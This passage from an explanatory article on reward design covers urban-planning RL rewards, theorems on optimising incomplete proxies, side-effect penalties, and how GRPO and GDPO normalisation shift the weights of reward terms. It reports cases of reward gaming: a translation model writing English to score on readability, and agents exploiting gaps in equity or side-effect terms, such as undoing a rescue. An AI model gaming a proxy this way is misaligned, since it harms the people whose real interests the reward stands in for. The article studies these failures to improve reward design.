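Designers of city-planning systems can choose very different quantities. In an early system, Qian, Mao and colleagues (2023, *AI Agent as Urban Planner*) set some of the benefits by hand, scoring each land use 0, 0.5 or 1 for planners, developers and three income groups. Housing scores 0 for low-income residents and 1 for high-income residents, and offices score the reverse. An agent voting on behalf of low-income residents using these scores alone would have no reason to ask for housing.

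More recent systems calculate their reward terms from maps. *Intelli-Planner* (Yong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) redesigns neighbourhoods in Beijing, Chicago and Madrid. *Transit-Oriented Land Use Planning Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) chooses land uses and building densities around two metro stations in Shanghai.

| Aim | Yong and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
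|---|---|---|
| Service | Share of five amenity types within 500 metres of each residential area | Predicted metro ridership; mix of land uses |
| Ecology | Area of parks and open space, relative to a target | No term |
| Economy | Area of shops, offices and recreation near homes, relative to a target | Floor space near the station, favouring offices; volume of demolition and rebuilding |
| Equity | Gap between the best- and worst-placed residential areas in distance to a school or hospital | No term |

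Yong and colleagues give equal weight to these four terms and a fifth for satisfaction, which comes from a language model playing residents, developers and government, with no ratings from actual residents. The terms overlap. Shops, offices and recreation count towards both service and economy, while schools and hospitals count towards both service and equity. Some of this overlap is defensible, because the service term checks whether an amenity is nearby and the economy term measures its area. But parks count towards only one of the four map-based terms, so equal weights don't give everything on the map equal influence.

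The equity term has a bigger problem, because it rewards equal distances even when they are long. For schools, it takes the distance from each residential area to its nearest school, finds the gap in metres between the longest and shortest distances, and scores e^(−gap/800). It does the same for hospitals and averages the two scores. If the distances to a school range from 50 to 500 metres, the gap is 450 metres and the school score is 0.57. If the planner closed those schools and left every residential area exactly 3 kilometres from the nearest one, the gap would vanish and the school score would rise to 1. The equity term would gain 0.215, while the service term would lose only 0.2, because schools are one of its five amenities. Leaving aside any change in satisfaction, the total reward would go up, although every child would now have a 3-kilometre journey. Yong and colleagues don't report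 a plan like this, and it would be hard to draw one on a real map.

The ecology term has a simpler gap, since it gives a bare lot zoned as open space the same credit as a wood of the same size zoned as a park. Yong and colleagues also keep existing housing but let every other plot in the planned area be reassigned, with no penalty for demolition. A plan can therefore remove a working hospital and build another elsewhere with no penalty beyond the effect of any change in distances.

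Yang and colleagues penalise demolition by floor space, so demolishing an empty warehouse incurs the same penalty as demolishing a full apartment block of the same size. They acknowledge that their reward leaves out affordability, security of tenure and the risk of displacement, and that compensating displaced residents may cost more than construction. Even as a measure of physical disruption, the term is hard to interpret. When they raised its weight from 0.2 to 0.8, the feasibility score improved from 0.45 to 0.58, and they describe the new plan as keeping more of the existing buildings. But the demolition ratio they report rose from 0.34 to 0.47. This may be because the term combines demolition with rebuilding, so a plan that builds much less can demolish more and still score better.

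Yang and colleagues also showed a plan for Xintiandi, a historic district in central Shanghai, to a panel of 19 people with backgrounds in transport and land-use planning. Most panellists approved of its density and design. Some said it ignored the area's history and looked like a generic station development, and others worried that the office towers would make the streets hotter and less shaded. The reward has no term for any of these concerns. In a separate run, Yang and colleagues barred the agent from changing plots with shikumen, the city's traditional stone-gated houses, and the total reward fell from 1.04 to 0.69. Without that rule, the agent had a strong incentive to redevelop those plots, and the reward gave the houses no value beyond their floor space.

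### When a harm is missing from the list

A term missing from the reward has a weight of zero. *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, works out how much an agent will sacrifice as a result. In their model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The agent receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and keeps improving that proxy for as long as it can.

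Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every unlisted attribute ends at its minimum. The proof is that if an unlisted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a listed one, so the process wouldn't have converged. In the power example, suppose the reward has no household term and the agent can choose the height of the dam. If each extra metre floods a few more homes and earns one more dollar, the agent will keep raising the dam until no homes are left in the valley.

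"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates the model with a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. If the system starts at 2, 2, 6 and 6, utility is 16. As the agent shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility can rise to 20, with all four at 5. But shifting more resources still raises the proxy, so the agent continues until it reaches about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where utility is 14.1. Someone watching only revenue and engagement would see both rise throughout.

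The second theorem gives a condition under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that some attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough. The condition, called compactness, is that for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than the chosen level.

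Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the attribute may not be able to fall far enough to cause a net loss. In Neth's example, utility is the sum of happiness and beauty, neither can go below zero, and the proxy counts only happiness. The agent ends with a utility of about 4.25, which is a loss if the world started with 3 of each but a gain if it started with 2 of each. The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, even though proxies can clearly fail when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

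Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some unlisted attribute is above its minimum today, and every achievable state in which it hits that minimum is worse than today. By the first theorem, optimising the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than they started. This condition seems much easier to apply. The power authority only has to ask whether any income it could realistically earn would make up for an empty valley. If not, leaving households out will eventually do more harm than good, though neither Neth's argument nor the original theorems show how soon.

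A proxy can include every quantity that matters and still get the trade-offs wrong, as happened with the restaurant agent in the first section. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* proves that the worst result such a proxy can produce is the worst point on the Pareto front. Suppose the authority's true values are $190 a tonne and $100,000 a household, which make wind the best of the three plans and coal the worst, with a value of 5. A proxy that uses $50 and $50,000 instead will choose coal. Wrong prices can't make it choose the second coal plant, which is dominated and would be worth −35. The theorem shows that such proxies exist, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce one.

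Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two fixes. The designer can make the agent hold every unlisted attribute constant, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain, or revise the proxy at regular intervals to list the attributes that people currently care about most relative to the resources those attributes use. Under further assumptions, combining the two reaches the best possible state. Neth objects that both require the designer to measure, or at least control, everything that matters, when the inability to do so was the reason for using a proxy. Neth suggests the less demanding approach of monitoring whether things are getting better or worse overall and stopping when they get worse. That seems sensible for a tax that a government can repeal, but it is less useful for a dam, because the valley will already be flooded when people notice the damage.

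### Penalising change in general

If the designer can't list every harm, another option is to penalise disruption of any kind. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward at each step as

r − β·d

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β is the weight on that deviation. They want an agent that walks around a vase instead of through it, but still breaks eggs when asked for an omelette.

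The obvious baseline, the world as it was when the agent started, gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that would have happened without it. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a restaurant conveyor belt carrying sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalised for any departure from the starting state takes the dish off the belt. A power planner with this baseline might try to stop young people from leaving a village that was already shrinking.

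A better baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. This removes the reason to interfere, but it can lead the agent to undo what it was rewarded for. In another example, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would have carried it to destruction. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. After collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty.

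Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing for that one step, a baseline they adapt from earlier work by Turner and colleagues. The agent is penalized for each change once, when it makes it, and gains nothing by undoing a rescue. To catch delayed effects, they project both cases forward, assuming the agent does nothing afterwards. This is important for pollutants like carbon dioxide, which does most of its damage long after a power station emits it.

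The designer also has to choose how to measure deviation from the baseline. One simple measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But this reaches its maximum once the agent has done anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases is penalised no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead averages, over every possible state of the world, how much harder the agent's action has made that state to reach. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces the states with a set of arbitrary goals and averages how much the action has changed the agent's ability to achieve them. As Krakovna and colleagues define them, relative reachability penalises only losses, while the attainable utility measure also penalises gains, so a planner using it would be penalised for a new transmission line that opened up more options.

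Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and measure in small grid worlds. The simple measure did not distinguish large irreversible changes from small ones under any baseline. Agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility with the step-by-step baseline avoided all three kinds of bad behaviour. These tiny environments were built to expose these particular faults, and the researchers don't claim to have a complete solution.

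Either measure would also be hard to apply to a real region without bringing back the problem it was meant to solve. Relative reachability gives every state equal weight, so a future that differs by the position of a rock counts as much as one that differs by the existence of a village. A planner also can't enumerate every possible future, so someone has to choose which futures or goals to include and how much each counts. A harm that affects none of them then carries no penalty.

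Then there is β. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the authority considers ten possible futures for the region. The coal plant rules out four, the hydro plant six and the wind farm one, so their deviations are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1. Building nothing scores zero and rules out none. Starting from the scores at $50 a tonne and $50,000 a household, the agent's choice depends on β as follows:

| β, in millions of dollars | Agent's choice |
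|---|---|
| Below about 57 | Coal, as if there were no side-effect penalty |
| From about 57 to 580 | Wind with storage |
| Above 580 | Build nothing |

The range of useful values for β can be wide or empty, depending on how much the shortcut is worth. Suppose breaking the vase and breaking the eggs each count as a deviation of 0.2, and the omelette is worth 10. If the shortcut through the vase is worth 1, any β between 5 and 50 protects the vase and still allows the omelette. If the shortcut is worth 20, β has to exceed 100 to protect the vase, and the agent then won't break the eggs either, because the penalty is larger than the value of the omelette.

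## Units, ranges and spread: why the written weight is not the real one

The effect of any weight in a sum depends on the size of the numbers it multiplies, just as whether a given β protected the vase did. A term affects the agent's choice only through the differences between options. If all three power plans emitted 500 kilotonnes, the carbon penalty would lower every score equally, and the agent would choose the same plan whether the price was $50 or $5,000 a tonne.

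A term's effective contribution is its weight multiplied by its spread across the available options. For a handful of plans, the spread can simply be the range, from the lowest value to the highest. For larger samples, researchers usually use the standard deviation. In the power example, income has a range of $40M, emissions 480 kilotonnes and displacement 400 households, which gives these effective contributions in millions of dollars:

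| Price per tonne | Price per household | Income | CO₂ | Households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50,000 | 40 | 24 | 20 |
| $190 | $50,000 | 40 | 91.2 | 20 |
| $190 | $100,000 | 40 | 91.2 | 40 |

Income has the largest effective contribution in the first row, where coal wins. In the other two rows, carbon has the largest and coal comes last. These contributions depend on the set of plans as much as on the prices. If the authority ruled out coal, the remaining plans would differ by only 30 kilotonnes, and carbon's contribution at $190 a tonne would fall from $91.2M to $5.7M.

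### Wrong units

Suppose the designer enters the carbon price as 0.05, meaning $0.05M per kilotonne, but the software logs emissions in tonnes. The penalty is then 1,000 times too large. Coal's penalty becomes $25 billion instead of $25M, and the scores are −24,900 for coal, −2,430 for hydro and −941 for wind. The agent picks wind because each tonne avoided is now worth $50,000. It will accept only one extra tonne of carbon to spare a household, instead of 1,000.

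Scores like these would probably alert someone, but the opposite mistake is harder to catch. If the weight is set per tonne and the software logs kilotonnes, coal's penalty shrinks to $25,000 and the agent picks coal, which is also the right choice at $50 a tonne. The error would show only if the authority later raised the price to $190 and the agent kept choosing coal when it should have switched to hydro.

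### Scaling by the range

Designers often guard against unit errors by normalising, which means rescaling every term to a common range or spread before adding them. Min-max scaling gives the best available value of each term a 1 and the worst a 0, with the rest in proportion. The scores are then the same whether the software logs tonnes or kilotonnes. With equal weights, the three plans score as follows. The last column shows the effect of adding a fourth plan that earns nothing, emits 100 kilotonnes and displaces 100 households.

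| Plan | Income | CO₂ | Households | Average | Average with fourth plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 1 | 0 | 1 | **0.667** | 0.667 |
| Hydro | 0.750 | 0.938 | 0 | 0.563 | 0.613 |
| Wind with storage | 0 | 1 | 0.950 | 0.650 | **0.850** |
| Fourth plan | – | – | – | – | 0.528 |

The fourth plan is worse than wind on every count, yet adding it makes wind beat coal. Decision analysts call this rank reversal. The new plan widens the income range from $40M to $100M, so each million dollars counts for two fifths of what it did before. Equal weights amount to prices of about $83 a tonne and $100,000 a household with three plans, but $208 and $250,000 with four. Nobody chose either pair of prices, and a supporter of wind could bring about the second by submitting a plan that had no chance of being chosen.

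Fixed prices don't have this problem. At $50 a tonne and $50,000 a household, the fourth plan scores −10 and the other scores don't change. A designer who prefers scaled terms can get the same stability by choosing the endpoints in advance, say $0 to $100M for income, and keeping them when plans are added. The weights then have to suit those endpoints, and people often fail to adjust them, as the next section describes.

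### How GRPO combines rewards

A learning agent's options are whatever it tries, so the spread of each term keeps changing during training. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the formula that Wang and colleagues analysed in the first section, is a popular way to train language models. It takes several answers to one question and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average total score from the answer's total, then dividing by the standard deviation of the totals. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

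Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, work out what this does to the balance between terms. Any score equals its term's average plus σ·z, where σ is the term's standard deviation and z is the number of standard deviations by which the answer beats the average. Subtracting the group's average total removes the averages and leaves

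σ₁z₁ + σ₂z₂ + … + σₙzₙ

Adding up rewards without weights is equivalent to standardizing each reward and weighting it by its standard deviation, σ. If the designer gives a reward a written weight w, its effective contribution is w·σ.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that if the reward terms are uncorrelated, the correlation between a term and the advantage is the term's standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. For two such terms with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the agent learns almost entirely from the second.

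A reward's large spread may have nothing to do with its importance. Ichihara and colleagues gave an agent 50 options and three rewards based on the same underlying quality, with random noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. They also subtracted a tenth of the first reward from the second to make the two conflict. GRPO improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, because the noisiest one dominated the learning signal.

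Ichihara and colleagues found a more practical failure when they trained small language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another, which varied more, for readability. One model learned to write simple English instead of Japanese, because the readability formula gave it a nearly maximum score for avoiding difficult Japanese words. In a similar test with Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO-trained model's outputs were not in Chinese, up from 14.7% before training. Normalising each reward separately reduced this to 5.6%. The readability formula was also defective, and when they added a large penalty for the wrong language, GRPO's figure fell to 1.2% and its overall quality was close to that of separate normalisation.

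### Normalising each term first

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the chipmaker NVIDIA also object that GRPO gives different outcomes the same signal. Suppose a model writes two answers, and each can earn two rewards of 0 or 1. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns one reward, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the better answer earns both rewards, the advantages are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the larger gap. Liu and colleagues think the second case should teach the model more.

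Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRLa*, apply the same criticism to rewards that vary continuously. In image captioning, an accurate but clumsy caption and a fluent but less accurate one get the same advantage whenever their totals match. This is a fault only if the designer didn't intend the weights as exchange rates. If the designer did, two outcomes with the same total are equally good, and the agent should treat them alike.

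GDPO normalises each reward within the group, then multiplies the results by their weights and adds them. It then normalises the sums across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't inflate the signal. Without this last step, some training runs failed to converge. Before the batch step, the better answer in the two-answer example now gets 0.71 for earning one reward and 1.41 for earning both. Ichihara and colleagues had published the same per-term normalisation, without the batch step, four months earlier.

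GDPO still fails to distinguish some outcomes, including one that Liu and colleagues say it separates. In that case, three answers earn one point each, two of them on the first reward and the third on the second. Every answer's second reward is therefore one minus its first, so with equal weights the two normalised scores cancel and all three advantages are zero, as they are under GRPO.

Liu and colleagues tested both methods on three kinds of task. In the first, they trained models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to call software tools correctly and in a set format. Averaged over five runs, the smaller model's accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and its rate of correct formatting was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. For the larger model, GDPO was 1.7 points better in accuracy and 0.6 points better in formatting.

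In the second, models solved maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). These are the results on AIME, a hard competition for school students:

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Correct | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
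| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Correct | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Correct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over the limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models, though both methods gave up some accuracy for brevity. The two were closer on easier maths tests, where GRPO was sometimes slightly more accurate. In the third task, programming, GDPO raised pass rates by 1.1 to 3.3 points on four benchmarks when the rewards were for passing tests and for short, correct answers. When Liu and colleagues added a reward for code that runs without errors, pass rates were about equal and GDPO's programs had fewer bugs.

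Other groups have had less consistent success with GDPO. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) reports an average accuracy gain of 2% over GRPO on questions about images. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on programming with seven rewards and four model sizes. GDPO's average pass rate was within 0.2 points of GRPO's at three sizes and 1.6 points higher at the largest. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training on a small budget, Verma (2026) titles the chapter on GDPO "The Per-Channel Idea That Failed", where a channel is one reward.

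### When lowering a weight changes little

Liu and colleagues also tested whether designers can set priorities through the weights. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and trained the 7-billion-parameter model with four different weights on length. They repeated the runs with a conditioned reward, which gives credit for a short answer only if the answer is also correct. The table shows the share of AIME answers that went over the limit.

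| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

With the ordinary length reward, cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed behaviour, and going from 0.75 to 0.5 slightly reduced the share of long answers. The share rose clearly only at 0.25, and even then stayed far below the 85.6% before training. Liu and colleagues argue that writing less is much easier than solving a competition problem, so the model maximises the length reward first whatever its weight.

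The arithmetic of normalisation probably contributes too. Suppose a model writes 16 answers, all correct, and one is too long. Under GRPO, the total rewards differ only in the length term, so its weight cancels from the numerator and denominator. The long answer gets an advantage of −3.75 whether the weight is 1 or 0.01. Under GDPO, the weight still has an effect, but the normalised length score for that answer is also −3.75 because a single failure is far from the group's average. A weight of 0.25 reduces it to −0.94, about what a long answer gets at full weight when half the group is too long.

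With the ordinary reward and equal weights, a short wrong answer earns 1 point, the same as a long correct one, but with the conditioned reward it earns nothing. The model can therefore no longer score by giving up on the problem, and Liu and colleagues found that early in training its accuracy fell only slightly. At equal weights, conditioning raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%.

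The weights also became more predictable, since every cut led to more long answers under both methods, but the increases were not proportional to the cuts. GDPO's share of long answers rose by almost 20 points at the first cut and then by less than one point over the next two, while GRPO's rose more evenly. A conditioned reward is also no longer a weighted sum of separate terms, because the value of brevity depends on correctness.

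### Two other ways to rescale

Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, estimate a separate advantage for each reward term when training robot controllers. They subtract each term's average, then divide every term by the same number, the standard deviation of the sum. They considered standardising each term separately but decided against it because that would remove the terms' relative scale. Dividing by one number keeps the ratios between terms, so in the power example it would scale all the scores by the same factor and leave the exchange rates as the designer set them.

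This also means that a term with a large spread keeps its large influence. Munn and colleagues deal with neglected terms in a separate step. They work out how each term would change the policy, and where two changes oppose each other, they remove the opposing part from the one with lower priority. Task rewards, such as running at the right speed, take priority over terms they call regularisers, such as saving energy. Across 13 simulated robot tasks, the whole method improved on the standard algorithm by an average of 4.6%, with larger gains where terms conflicted more, but this doesn't show how much the scaling contributed. The designer of a public planner would need to set the priorities carefully, because classing income as the task and displacement as a regulariser would settle every conflict between them in favour of income.

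Bai and colleagues, at the Chinese company Meituan, instead normalise more heavily than GDPO. They argue, among other things, that a single extreme score can take most of the signal in a group. Their method sorts the answers by score, compresses the large gaps between neighbours with a logarithm, and spaces the answers along a bell curve according to the compressed gaps. An outlier still ranks first or last but no longer takes most of the signal.

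Bai and colleagues also criticise GDPO for double counting, since it gives two overlapping terms a full share each. Their method estimates the correlations between terms during training and transforms the scores to remove them, which reduces the double counting but does not eliminate it. For example, the fuel, carbon and levy penalties from the previous section all measured nearly the same thing. Together they would count about three times as much as a single carbon term after ordinary per-term normalisation, and about 1.7 times as much (the square root of three) after this transformation. A designer who notices the overlap can do better by deleting two of the three penalties.

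On a small model, the combined method beat GDPO on six of seven benchmarks, including instruction following, where it scored 83.6% against 78.6%. It did worse on creative writing, scoring 21.5 against 24.0 for GDPO and 30.1 for the untrained model. On Meituan's much larger LongCat-Flash model, Bai and colleagues compared it only with GRPO. Creative writing rose from 82.5% to 89.0%, while results in maths and coding were mixed. They also reduced the rewards for length and general quality when an answer failed its main requirement, so they didn't rely on normalisation alone to set priorities.

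### Exchange rates that normalisation erases

GDPO brings training back into line with the designer's intended preferences only if the designer wanted every term to have equal influence. Bai and colleagues praise it for this realignment, but if the designer has already expressed carbon and displacement in dollars, normalising each term cancels those prices. Suppose an agent proposes the three power plans as one group. Coal scores 0.27, wind 0.04 and hydro −0.31 in every row of the first section's price table, although each row had a different winner. Whether the designer set carbon at $50 or $190 a tonne, the agent would behave as if it cost about $77 and displacement cost about $92,000 a household.

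The designer can apply weights after normalising, as GDPO allows, but those weights then apply to a standard deviation instead of a tonne or a household, and the standard deviation changes from group to group. Three plans that displace 0, 1 and 2 households get the same displacement scores as three that displace 0, 200 and 400. A trivial harm in one group can therefore count as much as a grave one in another. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that giving rewards equal influence is a problem when their priorities differ, and give safety and style as an example. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents for caregiving conversations, says one limitation of GDPO is that safety becomes just one of five normalised rewards.

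The best evidence that this matters comes from *Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025), which trained a driving system with a reward that falls to zero if the car collides or leaves the drivable area, and otherwise adds up weighted scores for comfort, progress and keeping to the speed limit. In nearly 80% of the sampled groups of trajectories, no trajectory broke a safety rule, so the differences in reward came from things like comfort. GRPO divides reward differences by each group's standard deviation, which made these small differences as large as those in groups with a crash. Training with GRPO improved progress and speed compliance, but the collision score, where higher is safer, fell from 94.83 to 93.87. When a fixed constant replaced the standard deviation, the collision score rose to 97.32, and the progress score was about two points lower than under GRPO.

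Tang and colleagues normalised the total reward, so this isn't a direct test of GDPO. But GDPO also divides by the spread within each group, so it would magnify small differences in comfort in the same way.

Dropping the division by the standard deviation doesn't always help. When Liu and colleagues tried it on the tool-calling task, the smaller model never learned the required format (0% correct). With graded rewards, however, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found that training improved faster without the division, which treats a group scoring 0, 0.5 and 1 much like one scoring 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) suggests one reason the results differ: dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies the noise when scores are noisy and close together, but does little harm when scores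 are reliable.

Per-term normalisation seems most justified when a term's scale is arbitrary, such as the output of a neural network that grades readability, and least justified when the scale reflects a decision, such as a price per tonne. Ichihara and colleagues tested a compromise that resembles fixing the endpoints for the power plans. They measured each reward's average and standard deviation once, on an older set of translations, and used those constants throughout training. The model no longer sacrificed accuracy for readability, and it did almost as well as when rewards were normalised in each group. They warn that the constants can be wrong for other kinds of text, a mismatch that made learning unstable. The power authority would have the same difficulty if it set its ranges using small local plants and then used them to judge a large dam.

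## Setting weights by human judgement

Designers often get weights by asking people what matters to them. An official may say that the climate is twice as important as income, but the designer can't turn that into an exchange rate without knowing how many tonnes of emissions and how many dollars the official is comparing. Decision analysts have developed questions that ask for these amounts, and psychologists have tested how well people answer them.

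### Ratings, swings and trade-offs

In a direct importance rating, people score how important each aim is. In one common version, called SMART, they give the least important aim 10 points and then say how many times more important each of the others is. This is quick, but people can score an aim without having any particular amount of it in mind.

In swing weighting, the official scores the change from the worst to the best available result on each count. The official first imagines a plan with the worst result on every count, which in the power example means an income of $60M, 500 kilotonnes of carbon dioxide and 400 displaced households. They then pick the result they would most like to move to its best level, give that swing 100 points, and score the other swings against it. Suppose they give 100 points to emissions, 80 to displacement and 50 to income. The income swing is $40M, so each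 point is worth $0.8M.

| Swing | Points | Worth | Implied price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from $60M to $100M | 50 | $40M | – |
| Emissions from 500 to 20 kilotonnes | 100 | $80M | About $167 a tonne |
| Displacement from 400 households to 0 | 80 | $64M | $160,000 a household |

At these prices, wind scores 53.5, hydro 17.7 and coal 16.7.

In a trade-off question, the official gives an amount instead of a score. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The official compares two imaginary plans that each displace 400 households. One earns $100M and emits 500 kilotonnes. The other earns $60M, and the official says how low its emissions would have to be for the two plans to be equally good. An official with the values in the table would answer 260 kilotonnes, because a cut of 240 kilotonnes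 at $167 a tonne is worth the $40M difference in earnings. The same official would answer 116 kilotonnes to a similar question about displacement.

This method gives exchange rates directly, but its questions are harder. In *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) call them sometimes complex, often hard to understand and seldom realistic.

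### People adjust too little when the range changes

Suppose the coal developer fits equipment that cuts the plant's emissions to 260 kilotonnes without reducing its income. Emissions now range over 240 kilotonnes instead of 480, so that swing is worth half as much and should get 50 points. The implied price stays at $167 a tonne, and coal beats wind by 56.7 to 53.5. If the official still gives the swing 100 points, the implied price doubles to $333 and wind wins by 50.1 to 13.3. Even a small error can change the winner, because wind wins whenever emissions get more than 54 points.

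Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested whether people make this adjustment. They had 24 psychology students weigh six attributes of apartments and six attributes of sites for a liquefied natural gas plant, including environmental damage. The students then repeated both tasks with a different range on one attribute. For the gas plant, damage ran from zero to $16M in one version and zero to $12M in the other. The instructions told the students to take ranges into account.

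Four students couldn't follow the instructions. The other 20 produced 40 revised weights, of which 19 moved in the right direction and only one was correct. The required changes were fairly small, so some of the errors may have been noise. The errors also had little effect, changing the best option in only three of the 40 cases.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt then tried a simpler problem with 69 other students. A car buyer considers fuel economy twice as important as the car's weight, and then every car's fuel economy doubles, which makes the correct ratio of importance four to one. Of 34 students asked whether the importance weights should change, 24 said no and five gave the right answer. The other 35 were told that a change was needed, but only seven changed the weights in the right direction.

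Later researchers measured the shortfall with a range sensitivity index, which is 0 if people don't adjust a weight and 1 if they adjust it fully. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people adjusted too little with both direct ratios and a regression procedure, though they adjusted more with the regression procedure. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, lists von Nitzsch and Weber's index values as 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

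*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared all three kinds of question in two experiments. The table takes the index values that Monat reports for the three kinds and applies them to the coal plant with reduced emissions, keeping the points for income and displacement fixed.

| Method | Index | Points for emissions | Implied price per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
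| No adjustment | 0 | 100 | $333 |
| Direct rating | 0.12 | 94 | $313 |
| Swing weighting | 0.62 | 69 | $230 |
| Trade-off questions | 0.63 to 0.78 | 61 to 69 | $203 to $228 |
| Full adjustment | 1 | 50 | $167 |

Swing and trade-off questions do much better than direct ratings, but in this example the resulting weights would all still favour wind when the official's own values favour coal. Trade-off questions also had their own bias in Fischer's experiments. They gave the most important attribute more weight than the other two methods did.

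Fischer's explanation is that people take more account of ranges when the task makes them compare amounts of different things. Another possibility is that people have their own ranges in mind. Monat describes work by Beattie and Baron in which people ignored ranges in five of six experiments. The exception used invented scales for leadership and social skills, so participants had no experience to draw on and had to rely on the range they were given. However, Monat also cites a study of apartment choices in which people adjusted their weights when the range of rents changed.

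### Asking about fixed scales

Monat concludes that analysts should stop asking people to adjust their weights to the range of available options. Instead, each person names a result they would call excellent and one they would call terrible, even if no available option comes close to either. These two results become the ends of a "global" scale, and ordinary importance ratings serve as the weights.

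Monat tested this on 42 students and staff at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, using three cars priced within 1% of one another. The Cavalier cost $100 less than the Saturn and had the same performance, but its fuel economy and style were slightly worse. With global scales and importance ratings, everyone's scores favoured the Saturn. With swing weights and scales that ran only from the worst of the three cars to the best, six people's scores favoured the Cavalier. In a similar test with televisions, 23% of people's scores favoured the slightly cheaper and worse set under swing weighting, and none did with global scales. In a test with guitars, the two methods gave similar results.

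People for whom the two methods disagreed about the cars had given a $200 difference in price a median swing weight of 0.33, against 0.11 for everyone else. The methods seem to have disagreed because these people rated the importance of price in general rather than the importance of the $200 difference.

However, Monat designed these tests to expose the weakness of narrow scales, and a buyer could reasonably prefer saving $100 to gaining one mile per gallon and a point of style. Global scales also make the weights depend on the endpoints, which vary between people. The price that participants considered terrible for a family car ranged from $22,000 to $60,000.

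The power authority would face the same problem. If an official gives 50 points to income, on a scale of $0 to $200M, and 100 points to emissions, on a scale of zero to 1,000 kilotonnes, the implied carbon price is $400 a tonne. If the official instead extends the emissions scale to 2,000 kilotonnes as the terrible result but gives the same points, the price falls to $200 a tonne.

Monat suspects that using swing weights with global scales would correct for range twice. That seems mistaken, because a weight has to match the range of its scale no matter how the analyst chose the endpoints. A public planner could ask swing questions about endpoints fixed in advance, as some analysts already do, so the official would know how many tonnes each answer covers.

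### The starting point affects the answer

People also tend to stay too close to the number they start from, a bias called anchoring. Sun and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which both SMART and swing weighting gave too much weight to minor attributes and too little to major ones.

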